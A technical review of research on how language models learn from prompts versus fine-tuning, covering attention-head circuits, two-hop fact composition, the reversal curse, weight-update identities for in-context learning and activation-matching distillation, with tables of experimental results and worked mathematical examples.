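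They tested this in GPT-Neo-1.3B by disrupting activations and listing the six attention heads to which the output was most sensitive. Fine-tuning on 1,600 problems replaced one of the six heads on the list, while prompting with 32 demonstrations replaced five. (The paper counts six, but one head appears in both the original and prompted lists.) That head was the only one shared by the prompted and fine-tuned models' lists. Demonstrations without the shortcut replaced two heads, so the presence of demonstrations doesn't explain the full difference.

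The prompted and fine-tuned models must differ somewhat in the heads they use, because only the prompted model has demonstrations in its input. It could use extra heads to gather information from them and still share later steps with the fine-tuned model. A list of the top six heads isn't enough to rule this out. Such a list also exaggerates small changes, since a head that drops from sixth place to seventh disappears from it.

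Circuit shift also doesn't explain well which method is more accurate. Prompting was more accurate than fine-tuning in GPT-Neo (55.6% against 46.6%). But on the same kind of arithmetic, fine-tuning was more accurate in four of the seven models that Yin and colleagues tested, by 21 to 40 percentage points, and they didn't compare heads in those models. The circuit shift is evidence that prompting and fine-tuning can depend on different heads, but it comes from one small model and one task.

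### When fine-tuning weakens learning from prompts

Fine-tuning could make a model worse at using demonstrations if it changes heads that in-context learning also relies on. For linear attention, *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) found that training all the attention weights to improve zero-shot performance can harm in-context learning. Training only the value matrix improves zero-shot performance while preserving in-context learning. A likely reason is that value-only training doesn't change how a head matches the query with the demonstrations.

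Lee and colleagues also found that adding demonstrations to the training objective improved in-context learning mainly on the task in the training data and weakened it on other tasks. Their experiments on synthetic and real data agreed with the theory's qualitative predictions, but the proofs cover only the simplified attention.

Attention patterns alone may not reveal such a loss. He and Hu (2026), in *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, compared two measures in Llama-2-7B. They gave the model the same query after correctly labelled demonstrations and again after the same demonstrations with their labels permuted. One measure is how far the attention weights at the last token move between the two prompts:

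d = ‖a_correct − a_permuted‖

Each a is a list of attention weights that add up to 1, so d can't exceed √2 (about 1.414). It reaches that limit when a head puts all its attention on one token in one prompt and on a different token in the other. A head that switches from one comma to another scores as high as one that switches between labels. The second measure is behavioural and equals the model's accuracy with correct labels minus its accuracy with permuted ones.

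He and Hu fine-tuned the model for 5,000 steps on a mixture of instructions. One version also had a training objective that rewarded a larger attention distance.

| Weights trained | Attention distance | Accuracy gap, arbitrary labels | Accuracy gap, multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.516 | 0.306 | – |
| All except attention | 0.492 | 0.302 | 0.025 |
| All except MLPs | 0.482 | 0.275 | 0.005 |
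| All | 0.500 | 0.188 | 0.035 |
| All, rewarding distance | 1.413 | 0.352 | −0.010 |

He and Hu emphasise the last row. The attention distance came close to its maximum, but the gap on multiple-choice questions stayed near zero, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 0.371 early in training to 0.279. At the end of training, the most attended token was a label in 26% of cases, down from 58% before training. The reward had mostly trained the heads to attend sharply to formatting and other unhelpful tokens.

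This doesn't show that the reward destroyed in-context learning. The ordinary fine-tuned versions also had gaps near zero on the multiple-choice questions, and the rewarded version had the largest gap on the task with arbitrary labels. The experiment shows that the measure is a poor training target, but it is weaker evidence of what normal fine-tuning does to a model's use of demonstrations.

The row for ordinary training of all the weights bears more directly on that question. The attention distance barely changed, but the gap with arbitrary labels fell by more than a third. Accuracy fell from 0.669 to 0.623 with correct labels and rose from 0.363 to 0.435 with swapped ones, as expected if the model followed the demonstrations less closely. The 95% confidence intervals for the gap before and after training overlap, and most of the results come from a single training run, so the decline needs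 replication. If it replicates, a model can lose some in-context learning while its attention responds to the demonstrations about as much as before.

### Two strategies in one small network

Researchers can observe in-context learning disappear in small transformers. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained models with two attention layers and no MLPs. Each sequence contained two handwritten characters with their labels, then a third character for the model to label. One of the first two always belonged to the same class as the third, so the model could copy that character's label. Each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could instead store the labels in its weights.

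A test with swapped labels shows whether a model uses the labels in its prompt or those it learned in training. Suppose character X has label 24 throughout training and Y has label 25. The test prompt labels X as 25 and Y as 24, then shows another X. A model outputs 25 if it uses the prompt and 24 if it uses its weights. Early in training, the models mostly used the prompt, but later they used their weights.

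Even with the later strategy, the model could use its stored knowledge only if the correct label appeared somewhere in the prompt, though it could be next to the wrong character. Without that label, the model's accuracy was barely above chance.

Both strategies used the same second-layer heads, which select a label and copy it to the output. Initially, the first-layer heads attended to the previous token, so each label carried information about the character before it. The second layer could then find the label of the matching character. Later, the first-layer heads attended to the current token instead, and the second layer selected whichever label had been paired with the query's class during training.

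Singh and colleagues tested this by combining weights from different stages of the same training run. They put the final second layer into earlier versions of the model. Versions from after the initial circuit had formed behaved almost as they had with their own second layer. When the researchers fixed the first layer at one stage and let the second layer keep changing, the model's behaviour stayed as it was at that stage. This is stronger evidence of sharing than the language-model studies provide, because the same second layer works with either strategy.

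Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". The slower strategy helps in-context learning emerge by developing second-layer heads that both strategies can use, and later takes over as the first layer changes. But in-context learning lasted when the demonstration and the query contained the same image of a character instead of two different drawings of it.

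Networks can also share the first step and differ in the second. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer models on sequences from a fixed set of random processes. In each process, the current symbol determines the probabilities for the next one. A model can estimate these probabilities from the current sequence, which works even for processes absent from training. It can also memorise the training processes and use the sequence only to identify which one produced it.

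In both strategies, the first attention layer attended to the previous symbol. When the models estimated the probabilities directly, the second layer acted as an induction head. When they used memorised processes, the second layer pooled information from across the sequence, and the MLPs helped to identify the process and retrieve its probabilities. With few training processes, the models memorised them. With an intermediate number, they first learned direct estimation and later replaced it with memorisation. Gibson and colleagues suggest that direct estimation persists above a second threshold, because the network can't reliably store so many processes.

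The conflict may also come from storing two kinds of information in the same activations. *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined models trained on handwritten characters. Models that relied on their weights grouped the queries by character, while those that learned from the prompt separated them by the label the demonstrations gave. Few models did both well. Chen and colleagues then built a network that encodes the demonstrations and the query separately and combines them with a dot product. It could learn from prompts and recall stored labels under a wider range of training conditions. But these small networks had to learn both abilities from scratch, whereas fine-tuning starts from a language model that already has them, so the two may compete less there.

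## Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Most of the tasks so far need one step, such as choosing a label or naming a capital. When a question needs two facts, the model has to use the result of one step in the next, so it matters more where each fact is and when the model reaches it. Suppose Anna's spouse is Ben, and Ben was born in Oslo. The question "Where was Anna's spouse born?" doesn't mention Ben, so the model has to identify him before it can find his birthplace. Researchers call this a two-hop question and Ben the bridge entity.

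A developer can give a model two facts by putting them in the prompt or by training the model on them. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers (chain of thought), it can usually combine the facts either way. The two methods differ much more when the model has to answer within one forward pass.

### Two routes to Oslo

Suppose the prompt reads "Anna's spouse is Ben. Ben was born in Oslo. The birthplace of Anna's spouse is". By the last "spouse", the model has processed both the name and the relation. An attention head at that position can match them with the first sentence and copy "Ben". A head in a higher layer can then match "Ben" with the second sentence and copy "Oslo" to the answer position. The two steps must happen in that order, but many pairs of layers could perform them, because heads in every layer can attend to the sentences.

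The model can also start combining the facts before it reaches the question. When it processes "Ben was born", an attention head can copy from the opening sentence the information that Ben is Anna's spouse. Attention can then carry this information to the token "Oslo", so at the answer position the model only has to look up the birthplace of Anna's spouse. If the two sentences come in the opposite order, attention can carry "Oslo" to "Ben" instead. The architecture permits all these routes, though a particular model may not have learned them.

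When both facts are in the weights, the model can't look them up in the prompt. Some component in the lower layers, probably an MLP, has to map "Anna's spouse" to a vector representing Ben and add it to the residual stream. A component in a later layer then has to map that vector to Ben's birthplace, Oslo. If someone asks directly where Ben was born, his name enters at the first layer, so any layer can hold his birthplace. If someone asks where Anna's spouse was born, the vector for Ben might not appear until layer 9. The model then can't use a birthplace stored only in layer 5, because layer 5 has already run. Chain of thought avoids this problem because the model produces "Ben" as a token, which goes back in at the first layer.

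### Training on fictional couples

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this kind of question in *The Two-Hop Curse*. They invented 693 couples and fine-tuned models on who was married to whom and where each spouse was born, phrasing every question in 30 ways. To teach the models to combine facts, they also included the two-hop question for 450 of the couples, answered both with and without written reasoning. They then tested the models on the other 243 couples, whose two-hop questions never appeared in training.

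Llama 3 8B Instruct learned the individual facts perfectly and answered most of the two-hop questions when it could write out its reasoning, but it got none right when it had to answer immediately. Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o also did no better than chance when answering immediately. Balesni and colleagues also checked the loss in the two open models, because a model could be making progress without yet ranking the right city first. The loss was about the same for the right city as for a city taken from another question, so they found no sign of partial success.

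In that experiment, every fact had its own training document. They then varied where the facts appeared:

| Source of the two facts | Immediate answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuning documents | 0% correct, loss at chance |
| The same fine-tuning document | Accuracy above zero |
| The prompt, along with facts about ten other couples | Accuracy above zero |
| One from fine-tuning, one from pretraining | About 20% correct |

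The same-document result may not involve two steps. If "Oslo" comes after "Anna" in a document, ordinary next-token training can link Anna directly to Oslo, as Balesni and colleagues point out. When they put facts about other couples between a couple's two facts, accuracy fell. With ten other couples it was at chance, although the loss was still better than chance. The baseline for the result with facts in the prompt is also above zero, because a model that picked one of the eleven birth cities in the prompt at random would be right about 9% of the time.

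The mixed case is better evidence that a model can combine facts internally. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on small sets of facts that linked fictional people to real things, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked questions that required a second fact, such as who created her favourite language. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the facts it already had, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions immediately. If it needed both facts, it could have scored at most about 65%, so it combined them in around three in ten of the cases where it could have. Nadia is fictional, so no training document could have linked her to Scala's creator. The failure with fictional couples therefore isn't a general inability to combine separately learned facts.

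Larger models are also unreliable at combining two real facts. Balesni and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 405B on questions that required two facts, both of which it knew. Without written reasoning, it got every question wrong in around half of the categories. Its successes in the other categories are hard to interpret, because some pretraining documents may state the two facts together.

### Looking for the bridge entity

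If models fail because they identify the bridge entity too late, we should be able to see the delay and correct it. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues tried both in *Hopping Too Late* (2024), using six Llama and Pythia models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. One of their prompts was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each model, they removed questions it could still answer without the starting entity (here, "Imagine") or without its relation to the bridge entity ("performer"), since those don't require the model to identify the bridge entity.

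Researchers used a method called Patchscopes to find out which person an activation represented. They inserted the activation into a separate prompt that led the model to describe an entity, then read the description. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, Lennon first appeared at the token "Imagine" around layer 9 on questions the model answered correctly. The answer first appeared at the final token around layer 14.

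Biran and colleagues also examined questions that a model got wrong even though it could recall both facts. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared on average three layers later on these questions than on questions the model answered correctly, as the layer-order explanation predicts. The delay was smaller in three of the other models, and in the remaining two the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier. Patchscopes found the bridge entity at that token in only 46% of Llama 3 8B's questions, whether the model was right or wrong, so the averages leave out more than half the cases.

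Their causal test, back-patching, gives lower layers information that normally reaches only higher ones. They ran a prompt, saved the activation from one layer, then ran the same prompt again and inserted the saved activation at the same token in a lower layer. The layers above that point then processed it again, which gave them another chance to use what they had already worked out. The table shows how many of the failed questions this could correct:

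| Model | Back-patching at the end of "Imagine" | Back-patching at the final token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

These percentages show what is possible with the best choice of layers, not how well a practical method would work. Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has about 500 pairs. With that many pairs, some successes could be accidental, although a model is much less likely to produce the right name by chance than to pick the right one of two labels.

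Back-patching also gives the model more processing in general, so it could help with problems other than a birthplace or spouse being stored in too early a layer. It does show that the model's existing weights often contain enough information to answer the question, and that a single forward pass doesn't always use it.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute that models always work through the steps in layer order. They applied Patchscopes to two-, three- and four-step questions in Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model. On two-step questions, they found the expected order. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at the subject of the question around layer 5, and the answer at the final token around layer 10.

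On four-step questions, however, Llama's answer appeared at the final token at layer 4.2 on average, whereas the first bridge entity appeared at the subject at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. The third bridge entity also appeared before the first two, at layer 4.1. In GPT-J, the answer appeared around layer 9 on average, after all three bridge entities.

They suggest that the words of a question can make some answers likely before the model has identified every entity involved, and that attention in higher layers then selects among these candidates. For example, asking for the official language of a country makes a few languages likely, whichever country it is. Liu and colleagues kept questions if the model answered them correctly and also got all the separate facts right. That doesn't exclude questions a model can guess from part of the wording, which Biran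 and colleagues had tried to remove.

An answer that Patchscopes can find in a low layer may also have little effect on the output. To test this, Liu and colleagues corrupted individual activations and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, low-layer activations near the end of the question mattered more than those at its subject, especially on longer questions. In Llama 3 8B, low-layer activations near the end mattered much less than those at the subject. The early answer may therefore influence weaker models more. The layer-order account still fits two-step questions reasonably well, but it doesn't fully describe how models answer longer ones.

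### Where training stores a new fact

Both of those studies used facts from pretraining. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, examined where fine-tuning puts a new fact. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers, on facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo", then tested whether it could say which language people speak in John Doe's city. Here the new fact came first, followed by one the model already knew, the language spoken in Tokyo. In another dataset, the new fact came last. They taught the model that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe, then asked for the mayor of the city that contains a particular temple.

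Feng and colleagues describe three roles for a model's components. Informative components store the new fact in their changed weights. Upstream components prepare the input that retrieves it, and downstream components turn what comes out into an answer. Let R be how strongly the model favours the correct answer, for example its log-probability. If component C had weights W_C before fine-tuning and W′_C after it, its informative score is

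R[W_C ← W′_C] − R

This is the improvement from giving the original model the new weights of that component alone. A downstream component can matter even if its own weights haven't changed, so its score keeps the old weights and changes the input:

R[y_C ← f_C(z′_C, W_C)] − R

Here f_C is the function the component computes, y_C is its output, and z′_C is the input it receives when all the layers below have their fine-tuned weights. To score an upstream component, Feng and colleagues disabled it and measured how much worse the answer got, and whether the drop was larger when the layers above contained the new fact. They used a linear approximation of these scores to cover the whole model.

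For the fact about where John Doe lives, the informative components were mainly MLPs in the lower and middle layers at the tokens of his name, and the downstream components were MLPs and attention heads in the upper layers at the final token. When the new fact was the mayor's name, the informative components were mostly MLPs in the upper layers at the final token, and the lower MLPs at the temple's name were upstream. Some attention heads in the upper layers also stored part of the new facts.

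Feng and colleagues checked this by freezing some layers during fine-tuning. They measured the correct answer's rank, meaning how many of the other options the model considered more likely, so 0 is perfect:

| Layers frozen | "Lives in" fact | Conclusion about language | "Mayor" fact | Conclusion about mayor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
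| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| All (no training) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

The model learned the facts perfectly whether the trainable layers were low or high, but the choice of layers affected how well it could combine them. In the example, if the model learns that Anna's spouse is Ben only in its last eight layers, it can name him when asked but has hardly any layers left to look up his birthplace. If it learns that Ben was born in Oslo only in its first 24 layers, it can answer a direct question about Ben, but not one where it has to identify him first. Testing whether a model remembers a fact therefore doesn't show whether it can combine it with other facts.

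*Dynamic Weight Grafting* describes two similar routes, found by inserting selected fine-tuned weights into a pretrained model. The model can add the new information while processing a person's name, or recall it at the final token. Some facts required both routes, while for others either was enough.

### Why the right order isn't enough

These results create a problem for the layer-order explanation of the fictional couples. When Feng and colleagues trained without freezing any weights, training seems to have stored new facts in both lower and upper layers. If the same happened with the couples, Anna's marriage would be available in the lower layers and Ben's birthplace in the upper layers, as the two-hop question requires, yet the models still did no better than chance.

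Balesni and colleagues also tried to impose the order by training in stages, with different layers learning the two kinds of fact so that the model could retrieve them in sequence. The loss fell slightly but remained close to chance. They then added a training objective that rewarded the model for representing the spouse in its intermediate activations. The model learned to do this for couples in the training questions but not for new ones. Even if the facts must be stored in the right order of layers, that order may not be enough for the model to combine them.

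One proposed explanation is that the model represents Ben differently as an output and as an input. Training on "Anna's spouse is Ben" teaches the model to produce a vector that makes "Ben" the likely next token. Training on "Ben was born in Oslo" teaches it to respond to the vector that "Ben" creates when it appears in the text. If these vectors differ too much, the model can't use the output of the first lookup (Anna's spouse) to start the second (Ben's birthplace).

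As Balesni and colleagues acknowledge, a general difference between fine-tuned and pretrained facts wouldn't explain why the mixed case works. Perhaps the bridge entity has to be familiar. Tokyo and Scala appear in many pretraining documents, as inputs and as outputs, so pretraining may already have made their representations compatible. The fictional spouses were new people with single-token names such as "Hay", which already have other meanings. This is a guess, because neither group varied the bridge entity's familiarity separately.

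*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) gives further evidence that a model can recall a fact without being able to use it to infer other things. It distinguishes these inert facts from active ones, which do support such inferences. The inferences follow statistical tendencies rather than strict logic. Whether a fact would support them was better predicted by how easily a linear probe could read it before fine-tuning than by whether the model could recall it.

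### Learning to use stored facts

In-context learning depends on heads that formed during pretraining, and the same seems to be true of drawing conclusions from fine-tuned facts. Feng and colleagues propose that a model develops the necessary components when it is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. It can either memorise the consequence separately or learn to derive it from the stored fact. If the consequence comes first in training, the model has no stored fact to derive it from.

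They tested this with invented relations. They paired each city with a random animal, so if Tokyo's animal was the tiger, "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". Models learned the "dax" facts first, the "wug" implications first, or a shuffled mixture of both, and then learned new "dax" facts about other people. All of them had learned the original training data, but those trained on facts first or on the mixture could derive the new "wug" statements much better than those trained on implications first. The result also held in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B. Models trained on implications first still improved slightly, which the hypothesis doesn't explain.

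In a more direct test, Feng and colleagues tried to move the ability to derive implications from one copy of the model to another. They trained OLMo-7B on a set of facts F to get weights W_F, then on their implications to get W_F,Impl. The difference between the two should contain whatever the model learned in the later stage. They added it to a copy trained on F′, in which the same 80 people had different random cities:

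W_graft = W_F′ + (W_F,Impl − W_F)

Suppose John Doe's city is Tokyo in F but London in F′. If the difference stored only "John Doe wug the tiger", the grafted model would still answer "tiger". If the difference stored a way to get from a city to its animal, the model would answer with London's animal.

| Model | Rank of the animal implied by F′ | Rank of the original animal |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on F′ only | 9.13 | 8.55 |
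| With the graft | 1.13 | 3.30 |
| With a control graft | 8.38 | 0.43 |

The control graft came from a model trained on the implications without learning the facts first, and it mostly transferred the original answers. The main graft transferred the rule much better, although the rank of 3.30 shows that it also carried some memorised answers. Feng and colleagues created this ability through extra training, so they showed how pretraining could produce such components but did not observe it doing so. They also found that models could draw new conclusions from fine-tuned facts only at certain learning rates, so a failure in one experiment may be partly due to its training settings.

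### Reversing a fact

A model can have trouble using even a single fact if the question reverses the order in which the fact was stated. A model fine-tuned on "Anna's spouse is Ben" may fail to say whose spouse Ben is. Researchers call this the reversal curse.

The form of a weight update suggests why. After one gradient step, a weight matrix's output for a new input x changes by

−ηδ(u·x)

where η is the learning rate, δ the error signal and u the input during training. The model learns to predict "Ben" from the words before it, so u represents something like "Anna's spouse". When the question mentions only Ben, x is quite different. If u and x are nearly at right angles, their dot product is close to zero and the update has almost no effect. Even if it does have an effect, δ was calculated to make "Ben" more likely, not "Anna". This considers one matrix and one step, and a deep network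 could behave differently, but nothing in the training objective directly asks for the reverse. When the sentence is in the prompt, by contrast, an attention head can find it by matching either name.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two methods on the same data, mainly using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. One dataset described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. The test gave the description and asked the model to choose the right name from four options. The model was nearly always right when the whole dataset was in its prompt, but its accuracy was near zero after fine-tuning.

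A score near zero is worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Lampinen and colleagues explain that the fine-tuned model always preferred the names of other celebrities, which had followed descriptions in training. The score therefore reflects this learned preference as well as a failure to reverse the facts, and it probably understates what the model had learned about the correct names.

The advantage of prompting was smaller on 100 comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". Another dataset imitated real categories of animals and objects but used nonsense names. With that dataset, fine-tuning alone was enough for the model to reverse some facts correctly. The dataset also contained related facts that could indirectly support the answer. For example,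 if a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, knowing about the wings may help it connect eagles back to birds.

### Syllogisms and written-out inferences

Lampinen and colleagues also used 69 syllogisms, which, like the question about Anna, require combining two statements. For example, "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" imply that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuned models did better than chance, and models with the syllogisms in the prompt did much better. Both statements appeared in the same training example, so the fine-tuning result resembles the same-document case with fictional couples. Some of that result may come from association, because a model can learn that "troff" and "yomp" appear together without following the logic.

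To improve fine-tuning, they had a language model write out what followed from the training data. They asked it to rephrase and reverse each sentence, and in a separate prompt they gave it the whole dataset and asked for conclusions that connected one document with the rest. They then added the results to the training data, which distills in-context reasoning into the weights. This made fine-tuning about as accurate as prompting on the celebrity dataset, and often more accurate on the dataset of nonsense categories.

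For Anna and Ben, the new training data would include "Ben's spouse is Anna" and "Anna's spouse was born in Oslo". The model then no longer has to reverse or combine the original facts to answer a question. This is a practical solution, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning has become better at combining facts. If Ben also has a sister in Bergen, the training data may need to state that Anna's sister-in-law lives there before the model can answer a question about it.

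### When facts in the prompt don't help

A model can fail to combine two facts even when both are in the prompt. It still has to identify Ben in one layer before a higher layer can retrieve his birthplace, and the prompt may contain other people and cities that the model could attend to instead. If the model represents the answer as a city but doesn't connect Anna to Ben, every birth city in the prompt is a plausible answer. This problem doesn't come from how training stores facts, so it would remain even if the layer-order explanation were completely correct for facts in the weights.

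Lampinen and colleagues also found that longer prompts caused interference. For their largest datasets, they included only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, relying on the overlap between many of them. In preliminary tests, replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words made the model worse at reversing facts from its prompt. Prompting also hardly improved performance on categories for which the data gave only the larger category they belonged to. The model had to work out everything else from that, sometimes in several steps.

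Prompting does not generalise better on every kind of task. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* compared the two methods on formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Fine-tuned models were better at recognising new strings from the distribution they had learned from, and the two methods did equally well on strings from a different distribution. Performance varied substantially between models with in-context learning but not with fine-tuning. Recognising these strings doesn't require a model to look up a stated fact in either direction, which may be why prompting doesn't have the advantage here that it has with reversals.

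## Putting a prompt's effect into the weights

Lampinen and colleagues moved some of what models can do with a prompt into their weights by training them on written-out inferences. A more direct approach is to look for a weight change that makes the model respond to a query alone as it would if the prompt also included demonstrations. For a single query, a few lines of algebra give this change exactly, but finding one fixed change that works for every query is harder.

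### The exact change for one query

Suppose a layer's MLP receives the vector a at the answer position when the model reads the query alone, and a + δ when demonstrations come first. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W, so the demonstrations change the product from Wa to Wa + Wδ. To get the same product from the query alone, W needs a change ΔW for which

ΔW a = Wδ

Many matrices satisfy this equation. *Learning without training* proves that the smallest one, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

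ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a gives Wδ, because aᵀa = ‖a‖². Every row of ΔW is a multiple of aᵀ, so the matrix has rank one, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter. Any other solution adds a matrix whose rows are orthogonal to a, which increases the Frobenius norm without changing the product with a.

For example, suppose an MLP has one hidden unit with W = (1, 3), and that a = (2, 1) and δ = (1, 3). Then Wa = 5 for the query alone, and W(a + δ) = 15 with the demonstrations. Since Wδ = 10 and ‖a‖² = 5, ΔW = 10 × (2, 1)/5 = (4, 2). The new weights are W + ΔW = (5, 5), which give 15 on a without the demonstrations.

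In a real transformer, the residual stream also carries δ past the MLP, so matching the product isn't enough. The full version of the identity adds δ to the bias at the end of the MLP and makes both changes in every layer. The bias change does the same thing as adding a task vector. In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the patched model without examples matched the original model with examples to within about one part in a million at every layer.

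That match confirms the algebra, but it isn't evidence that the model learned anything, because the identity also holds for a network with random weights and for a prompt unrelated to the query. The identity doesn't require attention either. With a recurrent layer in place of attention, the weight changes were still exact, but they kept fluctuating as the prompt grew, whereas with attention they settled down. The exact update also doesn't reduce computation, because calculating δ requires running the model with the demonstrations first.

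### One change for many queries

The update above fits only the query that produced it, even if the demonstrations shift every query by the same δ. Consider two more queries in the example:

| MLP input for the query alone | Product, query alone | Product with demonstrations | Product with the patched weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| (−1, 2) | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| (4, 2) | 10 | 20 | 30 |

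The patch has no effect on (−1, 2), which is perpendicular to a, and twice the intended effect on (4, 2). In a real model δ also varies, because each query attends to the demonstrations differently. Each token of an answer also has its own a and δ, so the exact update would have to change with every token the model generates.

A fixed update can still be a good approximation. One method collects many queries, with inputs aₖ and shifts δₖ, and finds the single matrix Δ that minimises

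Σₖ ‖Δaₖ − Wδₖ‖²

This is an ordinary regression that predicts the demonstrations' effect from the query's activation. *Learning without training* tested it on a one-layer transformer that solves linear regression problems, fitting Δ on up to 100 queries and evaluating it on 100 others. When Δ was fitted on more queries, the patched model's outputs came closer to those of the model with the examples in its prompt. This simple setup is a favourable case, and the paper doesn't repeat the test on a language model.

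There are also rank-one solutions other than the smallest one. For any vector w that isn't at right angles to a,

(Wδ)wᵀ / (w·a)

has the right effect on a. If w has the same dot product with many different inputs, and the demonstrations shift them all by the same δ, one update works for all of them. In the example, w = (1, 3) has a dot product of 5 with both (2, 1) and (−1, 2). The resulting update is (2, 6), and it raises both products from 5 to 15. A fixed update therefore needs a direction that the relevant queries share, and the smallest solution for one query doesn't generally provide it.

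### Rewriting the attention cache

When a model processes a prompt, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (Chlon and Huang, 2026) shows that, for each attention head, the demonstrations' part of this cache is exactly equivalent to a weight change that depends on the query vector q. Unlike the linear-attention identity, this equivalence keeps the softmax.

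The head's output mixes what it would copy from the query's own tokens, o_S, with what it would copy from the demonstrations, o_D:

o(q) = (1 − α(q)) o_S(q) + α(q) o_D(q)

Here α(q) is the share of attention that goes to the demonstrations. To get o_D, the head adds up the demonstration values vᵢ, each multiplied by exp(q·kᵢ), and divides by the sum of those exponentials. Choose any reference vector q₀ and let tᵢ = (q − q₀)·kᵢ. Since exp(t) = 1 + t·φ(t), with φ(t) = (exp(t) − 1)/t, the sum before division is

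Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ)vᵢ = Σᵢ exp(q₀·kᵢ)vᵢ + [Σᵢ exp(q₀·kᵢ)φ(tᵢ)vᵢkᵢᵀ](q − q₀)

The bracket is a matrix acting on q − q₀. Like the weight change in linear attention, it is a sum of terms vᵢkᵢᵀ, but each term has a coefficient that depends on q. The sum of exponentials has the same form, with 1 in place of vᵢ.

With one demonstration token, k = v = 1 and q₀ = 0, the coefficient is φ(1) = 1.72 when q = 1 and φ(2) = 3.19 when q = 2. If it were fixed at 1.72, the head would compute 1 + 1.72 × 2 = 4.44 at q = 2 instead of the correct value, exp(2) = 7.39. Chlon and Huang call the error that a fixed edit leaves the transfer residual. They also show that if the edit changes the scores of different tokens by amounts that differ by no more than r, the log-probability of any token is off by at most r. The bound doesn't give the size of r for a real prompt.

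According to *Learning without training*, earlier work proved that changing a standard transformer's attention weights can't exactly reproduce a prompt's effect, and added special bias terms to get around this. Both identities are consistent with that proof, which concerns one permanent change for all queries, because they need a new change for each query.

### Training a model to match its own prompted activations

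In practice, researchers can train a fixed change to the weights, usually by context distillation, in which a model without the prompt learns to reproduce the outputs it gives with the prompt. Mishra and colleagues developed IA2 (ICL activation alignment), which also matches the activations inside the model.

They began by measuring how different those activations are after ordinary fine-tuning. They tested Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and Qwen3-4B on 100 test queries from each of several datasets. At the answer positions, they compared the attention outputs of the fine-tuned model with those of the base model given demonstrations. The outputs differed most in the middle layers, where the work on task vectors suggests that information about the task reaches the answer position.

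IA2 trains the middle layers to agree as well. For each training example, the researchers put the other examples in the prompt as demonstrations, let the model answer, and saved the attention outputs in every layer. They then gave the model the same query and answer without the demonstrations and trained it to reduce

L = Σᵢ ‖Aᵢ − Aᵢ*‖

where Aᵢ* contains the saved outputs for example i and Aᵢ the current ones. In practice this is a mean squared error. After this stage, they fine-tuned the model on the correct answers in the ordinary way. Both stages use the same few examples, but matching gets far more information out of each one. With a one-token answer, ordinary fine-tuning has a single loss at the output, whereas IA2 has a target vector in every layer.

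The targets come from a forward pass, so they follow layer causality, meaning that no layer's target depends on the layers above it. But during training, a mismatch in layer 20 also sends gradients to layers 1 to 19, so lower layers can learn whatever helps the higher ones match their targets.

### What matching gains

Mishra and colleagues measured calibration as well as accuracy. They grouped answers by the model's confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, the gap for that group is 0.20. The results for Qwen3-4B with four SST2 examples, averaged over five runs, were:

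| Method | Accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 85.4% | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.2% | 10.7 | 0.22 |
| Matching only | 82.7% | 6.4 | 0.28 |
| Matching, then fine-tuning | 90.4% | 2.3 | 0.06 |

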